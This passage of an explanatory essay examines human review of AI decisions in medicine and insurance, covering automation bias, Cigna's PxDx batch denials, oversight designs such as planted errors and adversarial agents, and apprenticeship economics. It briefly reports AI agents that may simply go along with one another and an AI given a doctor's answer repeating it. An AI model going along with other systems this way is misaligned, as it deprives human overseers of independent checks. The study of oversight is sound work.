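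In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, a group of doctors and investors, predicted in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI working alone would soon be better than doctors, with or without AI, at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. They argue that having people correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. They partly blame algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

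A reviewer can be prone to both algorithm aversion and automation bias, though the two seem contradictory. A doctor who cannot tell when the AI is wrong will accept some of its errors and reject some of its correct answers. Medical Economics also reports the essay's caveats that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal to or better than AI, for example when patients had unusual symptoms. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

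There is also evidence that people can improve on a strong system. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. People and machines make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their independent diagnoses are combined. A doctor who has already read the AI's draft no longer gives an independent diagnosis and is more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

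### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers miss most errors, a law requiring them could be worse than having no such law. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, made this argument in 2022 after surveying 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, Green concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems and create a false sense of security. For example, an insurer whose software wrongly refuses too many claims can answer its critics by pointing to the doctor who reviews each refusal. The critics may then stop asking for better software, even if the doctor catches very few of the errors.

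Other scholars have since applied Green's argument to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, also warns that the case for having a human in the loop assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

Green's argument is strongest where a reviewer takes the place of testing or repair. A poor reviewer can still help if the insurer also tests and corrects its software, and even the radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught some errors. But none of the insurance laws described earlier requires an insurer to measure what share of wrong drafts its doctors catch. Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set standards for how many errors the person and the system catch together, instead of requiring a person to be present. This would address Green's argument, but it would also let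 an insurer comply by improving its software and employing fewer doctors.

### Designs meant to improve review

Faas and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier work by Sterz and others. A reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The insurer's doctor has the power to change a draft but may lack the motivation if overturning refusals costs the company money. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. They also recommend breaks, moving reviewers between tasks, and several changes to the review itself.

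One safeguard is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This should prevent anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later judgements towards it, and it leaves a record of how often the reviewer and the AI disagreed. The evidence is mixed. Chanda and colleagues had every doctor answer first, yet the doctors still abandoned most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored 8.9% lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw the AI's answer first. But the AI in that trial was usually right, so following it generally helped. Answering first should be most useful when the AI is wrong, and the trial did not plant errors to test this.

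Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI's. Doctors who answered first gave their answers to the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. A system given the doctor's answer is apt to repeat it, so each has to answer without seeing the other's. The doctor therefore has to do the whole job before the AI contributes anything, which removes most of the time saved.

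Another recommendation is to plant errors in the AI's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. An insurer can take a sound draft, change a fact or misapply a rule, and withdraw the draft before it reaches a patient. This directly measures how many errors a reviewer catches, even when the AI knows more than the reviewer, because whoever altered the draft knows what is wrong with it. A reviewing doctor who misses too many errors can take a break, move to other work or retrain.

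Planted errors could also give the doctor a financial reason to read the files. In the earlier example, reading a file cost $50 of the doctor's time and caught an extra 1.5 errors per 100 files. If the insurer plants errors in 2 files out of 100 and notices every miss, a penalty of about $3,300 per miss makes reading worthwhile, however few patients appeal. This incentive does not weaken as the software improves, because the insurer decides how many errors to plant. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may aim for a good score instead of good decisions. Planted errors may also differ from the ones the AI really makes. And an insurer that profits from refusals has little reason to plant wrongful refusals unless a regulator requires it.

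Other AI systems can also warn the reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw figures on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. An insurer that trusts the traffic light could also use it to decide which recommendations a doctor sees at all, and would then need fewer doctors.

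Phan proposes a more ambitious design, adversarial orchestration, in which agents disagree and a person has to resolve the conflict. One agent produces an answer, another criticises it and a third looks at the problem differently. In the knee case, one agent might draft the refusal while another argued for the operation from the same file. The doctor could not simply agree, because there would be two recommendations. Phan suggests that fifteen minutes on a specific disagreement may engage a reviewer more than two hours reading a single output. Using models from different companies should produce more real disagreement, and Phan cites research in which different models found different kinds of flaws in coding agents' instructions.

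The evidence that this method keeps people engaged comes only from Phan's own writing project, and Phan acknowledges that it doesn't show the method works elsewhere. Phan judged their own engagement, and nobody compared the results with those of ordinary review. At one point, all three AI systems Phan used made the same recommendation, and Phan suspected they might just be going along with one another. If every agent makes the same mistake, the person has no conflict to resolve.

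Experiments on debate between AI systems give the idea some independent support. Margondai and colleagues report that debate raised the accuracy of less capable judges from 60% to 88% in an experiment where the debaters had information the judges lacked. The gains shrank or disappeared in other settings. An insurer's doctor can open the same file as the agents, so debate may help the doctor less. The method is also expensive. Phan recommends it only where decisions are few and the stakes are high, and expects lighter checks to remain the norm for high-volume work, where reviewers are most likely to stop paying attention.

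### If the system outperforms its reviewer

If the insurer's agent became so accurate that a doctor's review made its decisions worse on balance, the insurer would no longer have a safety reason to employ the doctor. It could still want someone to answer for each refusal, but patients would then be subject to more errors, which some people would accept. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, argues that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. His argument is about what kind of care people want, so it doesn't depend on how accurate the software is.

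Doctors who want to protect their licences would learn to agree with the system, because a doctor who signs a wrong draft can say that the system is nearly always right, while one who overturns a correct draft has to explain why. The more doctors feared a penalty, the less their review would add. An expert who always agrees makes the same decisions as a clerk who always agrees, so the insurer would have no reason to pay for the expert's training beyond what the law requires.

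Experts would still be useful where they can get information the system lacks. A doctor who phones the surgeon may learn why an operation is urgent when the file doesn't explain it. Experts could also plant errors as tests, audit samples of decisions and investigate complaints, although this would take far fewer people than reviewing every case. In chess, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but computers alone didn't surpass the best teams of people and computers until 2017, according to Medical Economics. Doctors may have something to add for longer, because a patient's file is often incomplete, whereas chess players can see the whole board.

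The law may still require human reviewers after they stop improving decisions. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the US payment system has no category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability assume that a person is supervising. An insurer that had to keep paying for reviewers' signatures when they no longer improved its decisions would have every reason to hire the cheapest qualified people and give them as many files as the law allowed.

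## How much trained labour a review requirement creates

The number of doctors an insurer needs depends on how many files it can give each of them. Four quantities determine the number of reviewers in any organisation:

- *V* is the number of decisions it makes in a year.
- *r* is the share of those decisions that a person reviews.
- *t* is the time a reviewer spends on each one, in hours.
- *H* is the number of hours each reviewer works in a year.

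The organisation needs *V* × *r* × *t* ÷ *H* reviewers. Suppose it makes ten million decisions a year, one in ten of which is a refusal, and each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year and stays in the job for 25 years. The table compares four ways of reviewing those decisions.

| Review | Hours a year | Reviewers | New reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, six minutes each | 1,000,000 | 667 | 27 a year |
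| Refusals only, six minutes each | 100,000 | 67 | About 3 a year |
| A 5% sample, six minutes each | 50,000 | 33 | 1 or 2 a year |
| Every decision, 1.2 seconds each | 3,333 | 2 | One every 11 years |

A law that requires only that a person review every decision could create 667 jobs or two. The wording of the rule therefore matters more to employment than whether a rule exists. Most of the insurance laws fix *r* for refusals but let the insurer set *t*, and the insurer has a financial reason to reduce it. Governments can also reduce *r* later, as Utah plans to do for one AI system by moving from full review to sampling.

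How often an organisation needs new reviewers (last column) affects whether it trains them itself. One that needs 27 a year might run its own training programme, while one that needs a new reviewer every 11 years will hire somebody trained elsewhere.

### Cigna's batch denials

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from a case at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a Cigna doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

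According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, less than half of what one full-time reviewer does in two months. At six minutes each, the same denials would have occupied 120 doctors for the same two months.

Cigna would probably not have hired 120 doctors, though. In the usual process, a nurse screens a claim before a doctor reviews it, and former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, said Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It estimated that PxDx would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than $135,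 so if a rule had forced doctors to read the files, Cigna would have kept paying for the tests. Patients would have benefited, but the rule would have created hardly any work for doctors. Muney said that reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors, but hiring them would make financial sense only for claims worth more than the review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a further Cigna statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Checking claims against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna has a point about AI, since the system dates from the early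 2010s. A company can reduce a doctor's review to a click with software no more advanced than this.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Nobody could read that in 1.2 seconds, so either the figure is wrong or the doctors did much less than Cigna says.

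The filing comes from a lawsuit that patients brought in federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued it complied because doctors used the system to issue the denials. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

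Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. At this stage Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the order does not establish how long the doctors spent on each claim. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

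If the patients win, insurers that promise a decision by a medical director will need the director to do more than click a button, but a court is unlikely to say how many minutes the director must spend on each decision. Insurers could also rewrite their plans to promise less, except where a law such as California's requires a doctor to decide.

Appeals may create more work than the original denials. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. If each appeal took a doctor half an hour, the appeals would take 7,500 hours, 75 times as long as the denials. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent doctor then overturned it, seven months after the test. A law that made appeals easier could therefore create more work for doctors than a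 law that required a doctor to sign each denial.

### Accountability elasticity

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* treats the Cigna case as an example of a wider problem. AI can produce another decision at very little cost, but a disputed decision still needs individual attention. The essay adapts a term from economics, "accountability elasticity", for how much an institution's capacity to explain, stop, reconsider and correct decisions grows as it makes more of them. It suggests imagining an organisation that starts using an AI system a hundred times as much, and asking who would review the additional decisions and answer to the people affected.

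In the staffing formula, low elasticity means that reviewers' hours grow more slowly than their caseload, so they have less time for each case. If an insurer issues ten times as many refusals and only doubles its doctors' hours, each refusal gets a fifth of the time, and a six-minute review shrinks to 72 seconds. The time per refusal stays the same only if the doctors' hours grow as fast as the number of refusals, which is an elasticity of one.

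The accountability argument holds only if the elasticity is close to one, because otherwise people will do a shrinking share of the work as automation spreads. The essay gives no measurements, but its author does not expect review to keep up by itself, writing that accountability grows "only when someone builds it".

An institution may also have a good reason to review a smaller share of its decisions as their number grows, because the sample it needs to estimate how often its software is wrong barely gets larger. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate within about 0.3 percentage points of the true rate, whether the institution makes ten million decisions or a billion. Reviewing that sample at six minutes per decision takes 1,000 hours, less than one person's work for a year. Sampling doesn't help a patient whose wrong refusal was not in the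 sample, but it can show the institution that its software needs repair.

### What could increase the demand for reviewers

If AI makes decisions cheaper, organisations could make more of them. An organisation that made twenty million decisions instead of ten million would need 1,333 people instead of 667 to review each one for six minutes. But the cost of review limits how cheap a decision can become. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a six-minute review costs $15, however little the software costs. Cigna could deny thousands more claims because PxDx had removed most of the cost of review. The number of decisions will probably grow fastest where people spend the least time on each one.

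Customers could create demand for human reviewers without any law if they were willing to pay extra for a person they can sue, as Spindler suggested in a post for The Open University. But Spindler gives no evidence of how much they would pay. For this to employ many experts, customers would have to pay for the time experts spend reviewing the work as well as for their names on it.

A staffing rule would have a more predictable effect, because it can fix *t* by law. If a reviewer may handle no more than ten files an hour, each file gets an average of at least six minutes of paid time. The United States already limits laboratory staff who screen cervical smears by eye to 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide. An inspector can check such a limit by counting files. The limit removes the employer's main way of saving money on review, though it cannot make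 a reviewer use the time well.

### Radiologists and AI reading tools

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have worked with AI for years while rules still required a physician to read the scans. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or ten at most. He has since said he meant only image analysis.

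The United States has about 10% more radiologists than it did ten years ago, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Carey, in *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, gives a lower figure of around $500,000 for standard daytime jobs advertised in early 2026. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that average pay had risen by 48% since 2015, though US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period.

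Sign-off rules explain part of this. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". These rules keep *r* close to one. But the requirement for a physician's reading is older than the AI tools, so it cannot by itself explain why demand for radiologists has grown.

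Growth in scanning explains more. US radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and scans became faster and cheaper. Mousa describes an earlier example from the 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. The change made radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

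Because the sign-off rule requires a physician to read every scan, growth in scanning adds to radiologists' work. Without the rule, hospitals could have sent some of the extra scans to software alone. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where no licensed person has to sign off. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Moderation mistakes usually matter less than a missed cancer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

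Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the figure at 48% for British consultants, who are fully qualified senior doctors. If AI halved the consultants' reading time, they would still have about three-quarters of their work. Radiologists' other duties protect their jobs whether or not anyone requires a signature. Some radiologists are less protected than others because, as a commenter on Mousa's essay pointed out, many now read scans remotely and rarely speak to patients.

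The AI tools have also been limited. Most of the products Mousa describes look for one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that did not supply the training data. Hospitals would have needed radiologists to make up for these weaknesses even without a signature requirement. So the growth of radiology does not show that sign-off rules will preserve jobs once software can do the whole reading better than a doctor.

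Radiologists have also had less time for each scan. US caseloads grew by 25% in about seven years, while the number of radiologists grew by only 10% in ten years. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would be three or four minutes each. In Britain, the number of complex scans rose by an average of 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultants rose by 3.9%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a rough accountability elasticity of about 0.66, though this leaves out work that hospitals sent to outside companies.

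A need for reviewers does not always create permanent jobs. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortage of about 2,300. Yet 38% of radiology departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024, because hospitals were short of money. Hospitals spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants. Much of that money still pays radiologists to read scans, but temporary doctors generally do less teaching.

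### Jobs created to oversee AI

None of these figures includes jobs created specifically to oversee AI. The vacancies are for radiologists, who read scans, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, but AI is not yet reducing workloads overall, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

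Checking AI output creates some work. Of the departments that use AI to help interpret scans, 15% told the College that it had increased their workload and 13% that it had reduced it, while most saw no change. One radiologist said an AI tool for strokes slowed work because radiologists had to check its output, which was often wrong, and then explain it in the report.

So far, existing staff seem to do this work. The College lists oversight of AI among radiologists' duties, along with teaching and research, and says consultants would need extra time for it. If oversight took each of Britain's roughly 4,400 full-time-equivalent consultants one hour of a 42-hour week, the total would equal about 105 full-time jobs. Hospitals could need this extra labour without advertising any jobs in AI oversight.

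## How apprenticeship pays for itself and what AI does to the bargain

A shortage of qualified reviewers gives employers a reason to hire them, but hiring someone another employer trained is usually quicker and cheaper than training someone new. British hospitals that froze hiring, for example, still bought radiologists' time from outside companies. The accountability argument works only if somebody spends years, and a good deal of money, teaching graduates to tell a sound output from one that only looks sound.

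The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why firms avoid this expense. Suppose an insurer spends $300,000 teaching a doctor to review claims, and the doctor's work is then worth an extra $100,000 a year to any insurer. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer the doctor most of that $100,000 as higher pay. The first insurer has to match the offer or lose the doctor, and either way it doesn't recover the $300,000. The problem affects general skills, meaning those many employers can use. A firm can more safely pay to teach people its own filing system, because no rival will pay extra for that knowledge.

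Becker reasoned that workers gain from general skills and so have a reason to pay for them, for instance by accepting lower wages while they learn. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) describes later research on why firms sometimes contribute too. Workers may find it hard to move, or rivals may not know how well a firm has trained its workers. But a professional licence shows rivals that its holder is qualified, so a rule requiring licensed signers may make poaching easier.

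### How juniors pay with their work

Few graduates have $300,000 to pay for training, and a bank that lends it to them cannot repossess what they learn. In the apprenticeship bargain, a junior instead does routine work for low wages and receives training as part of the reward. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary and makes teaching worthwhile for the partners. Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management told Kellogg Insight that he learned from his own mentor while spending much of his time "basically finding typos".

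In Garicano and Rayo's 2013 model, an expert who has all the knowledge trains a novice who has no knowledge or money. Neither can make a binding promise, and the novice can leave at any time and use whatever they have learned. An expert who taught everything on the first day would therefore get nothing in return. The expert does best by teaching gradually and taking everything the novice produces until the training ends. The novice accepts this because there is still more to learn. Real trainees do get paid, but often less than their work brings in.

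The length of the training depends on the interest rate. Let *Y* be what a fully trained person produces in a year, *r* the yearly interest rate and *n* the number of years of training left. A novice who leaves now keeps producing at their present level indefinitely. One who stays gives up *n* years of output and then produces *Y* every year. The two choices are equally good when the novice's present output is *Y* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n*, and the expert teaches just fast enough to keep the novice's output at that level. Over *N* years of training, the expert receives *N* payments, each worth *Y* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*N* at the start. Longer training brings more payments, but each is worth less.

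Suppose a trained lawyer produces $400,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%. Five years of training would be worth $1.24 million to the partner who provides it, ten years $1.54 million, and twenty years $1.19 million. The most profitable length is between ten and eleven years.

In general, the most profitable length for an apprenticeship is 1 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years. At that length, the novice starts out producing *Y* ÷ *e*, where *e* is about 2.72, or about 37% of a trained person's output, whatever the interest rate. The expert gives away the knowledge needed for this initial output because the novice would otherwise have nothing to pay with.

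The model sets no limit on how fast people can learn. Training takes years only because the expert wants to be paid, and Garicano and Rayo count the delay as waste.

### What changes when AI does the routine work

AI can now do much of the work that juniors do in exchange for training. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano said that this "devalues the currency" of the bargain. But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the junior more to learn and the senior more to offer. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes these effects as a rising floor and a rising ceiling, and Rayo calls the outcome a race between them.

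*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) uses an "expertise leverage ratio", defined in its latest version as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length is fixed. If the ratio is lower, the senior has less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then end it.

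An earlier draft by Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's value by what AI produces alone. Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) uses that definition for its "Rule of e". The earlier and later definitions give similar answers only if a novice who just outperforms AI produces little more than AI does.

The threshold is *e* because, even before AI, the expert started with a gift of knowledge that brought the novice up to 1/*e* of full output. If AI can only do work below that level, it replaces work the novice would have skipped anyway. If AI can do more, the expert has to give away more knowledge before the novice is useful.

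The 2013 paper also covers novices who start above that level. We can get rough figures for the lawyer by treating AI's ability as the novice's starting point. If AI does only simple research, a novice who just outperforms it produces $100,000 a year. If AI drafts and checks whole contracts, a novice must produce $400,000 a year to outperform it. In both cases, AI raises the trained lawyer's output from $400,000 to $500,000.

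| | Before AI | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained lawyer's yearly output | $400,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | – | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Novice's yearly output when training starts | $147,000 | $184,000 | $400,000 |
| Length of training | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Value of the training to the partner | $1.54 million | $1.93 million | $0.94 million |

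If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs the partner $1 million, the partner will take one on in the first case but not in the second.

Training can continue when the ratio is below *e*. At a ratio of 2, it would last a little over seven years and be worth $1.82 million, more than before AI because the trained lawyer produces more.

Shorter training could be an improvement, since the lawyer in the second case learns everything in 2.3 years. That is possible only because people in the model can learn at any speed. If judging a contract takes at least five years to learn, somebody has to support the trainee through the years when AI does better work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a change from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". This change should matter most in jobs that people learn mainly by doing.

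### Who learns from whom

Training can also get worse without any fall in the number of juniors. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy in which novices become experts by working beside experts. They learn tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down. In the model, each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

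Suppose 1,000 juniors start work in a profession and each expert who hires needs ten. The best 100 experts then train the whole generation. If software takes over half the junior tasks, each expert needs only five juniors, and the next-best 100 experts can hire the other 500. Output rises at once, because more experts work at full capacity and the software does the routine tasks better than juniors did. All 1,000 juniors still have jobs, but half learn from weaker teachers and will later be weaker teachers themselves.

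The displaced juniors would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills that nobody can verify or repossess. They can offer only their labour, which the software has made less valuable. The best experts therefore have no reason to take full account of what their trainees would later earn.

Ide's result depends on the assumption that expertise passes mainly between people who work together. Ide cites a study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and later return-to-office orders to compare software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. This supports the assumption, although AI tutors might one day provide similar feedback. Automation could also increase demand for juniors, rather than displace them, if it saved the best experts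 so much time that they took on more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about the effort people make to learn. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to know how shares and bonds work and also when he or she will need the money. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge together, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares.

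An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to make this effort. Each person who stops learning reduces the general stock of knowledge only slightly, but if enough people stop, almost none of it is left. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this collapse can happen if people cut their effort sharply in response to AI and the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold. Beyond some point, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. Better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely.

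An insurer's doctor who looks up an unusual operation for one file may later mention it to colleagues or help revise a guideline. A rule would preserve some of this work if it made the doctor read the file, but not if the doctor could comply with a click.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in this model are all alike and that its generations do not overlap, so there are no older people to teach the young, which is how expertise survives in Ide's model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also argues that collapse is not inevitable, and calls for research on how much people's effort actually falls. It cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline fits the model but does not show that programmers know less.

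### Entry-level jobs in the data

If AI is undermining the apprenticeship bargain, firms should be hiring fewer juniors while keeping their senior staff. Two large US studies have found this pattern.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP, through September 2025, to compare age groups in jobs with different exposure to AI. Employment in exposed jobs such as software development fell among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose among older workers. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the decline in early-career hiring at 16%. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does tasks itself instead of helping a person do them.

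Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. According to Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired more slowly. Promotions of existing staff rose, so the slowdown hurt people who had not yet been hired, while juniors who already had jobs were still moving up.

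AI is not the only possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies that had grown on cheap money had reason to cut back. Many had also overhired in 2021. Neither explanation easily accounts for the gap between age groups, because a general slowdown should affect older workers too. But a company that wants fewer staff may find it easier to stop recruiting graduates than to dismiss experienced people, which would produce a similar gap.

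Evidence from other countries is less clear. Friebel and colleagues describe research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where early-career employment also fell but firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff. If AI were the main cause, the job losses should be largest at those firms. Garicano calls the international evidence mixed, citing de Souza's work on Brazil. He also gives simpler figures in his Silicon Continent essay, such as a 30% rise in unemployment among new US graduates since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers. He calls this the weakest kind of evidence, because it shows only that the rise in unemployment came at about the same time as AI.

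Other studies have found that AI helps juniors most. In one experiment with 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34%. Garicano's explanation is that AI makes juniors more valuable while it only advises them, and replaces them once it can do the work alone. The payroll data provide little evidence of how current AI agents affect junior hiring, because they end in September 2025, when the best agents still failed at more than 97% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

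Firms may also train less for reasons unrelated to the loss of junior work. *Automation in the Wake of GenAI* (Gschwendt and Schilter, 2026) estimates that "pipeline erosion", the thinning of the route into senior jobs, accounts for less than a third of the average reduction in training, but substantially more where firms automate a large share of tasks.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

A profession can cut its intake for years before it runs short of experienced people. Suppose 1,000 people enter each year and each stays for 30 years, which gives 30,000 practitioners. Half of them have at least 15 years' experience, and these 15,000 are the people institutions would want to sign difficult decisions. Now suppose entry halves for ten years and then returns to 1,000 a year.

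| Years since the cut began | All practitioners | With at least 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 15 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 25 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

After ten years, the profession has lost a sixth of its members but none of its seniors. The number of seniors starts to fall only after year 15, five years after entry recovers, and by year 25 it is down by a third. If the profession had waited for that shortage before restoring entry, the cut would have lasted at least 15 years and the shortage would have been worse. Faster promotion could fill some of the gap, but with less experienced people.

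In a model by Friebel and colleagues, firms stop hiring juniors for a time when AI makes staff more productive, which creates a "lost cohort" with few chances to learn. When seniors later become scarce, firms hire many juniors again, and the next cohort does well. If the initial shock is large enough, these swings repeat before the number of juniors per senior returns to its old level.

If AI instead helps juniors learn faster, the firm permanently needs fewer of them to produce the same number of seniors. A fall in junior hiring therefore doesn't prove that a shortage of seniors is coming. In the example, a profession that halved its intake could maintain its number of seniors if the share of recruits who reached that level doubled, which is possible only if fewer than half reached it before.

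AI may also change how many seniors the profession needs. A graduate who starts in 2027 will have 15 years' experience in 2042, and nobody can predict with much confidence what a reviewer will add by then. An employer who expects the reviewer's job to disappear has little reason to train people for it. If employers stop training and turn out to be wrong, the resulting shortage of seniors will take decades to correct.

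### Whether a sign-off rule would pay for training

A sign-off rule could raise the expertise leverage ratio by making a qualified person more valuable. If only licensed lawyers may sign AI-drafted contracts, the rule raises the trained lawyer's value but not the unlicensed novice's. In the case with a ratio of 1.25, the right to sign would have to add about $590,000 a year to the lawyer's value to bring the ratio up to *e*. But it would have to add only about $78,000 a year to make training as profitable as it was before AI, and a strict rule might well add that much.

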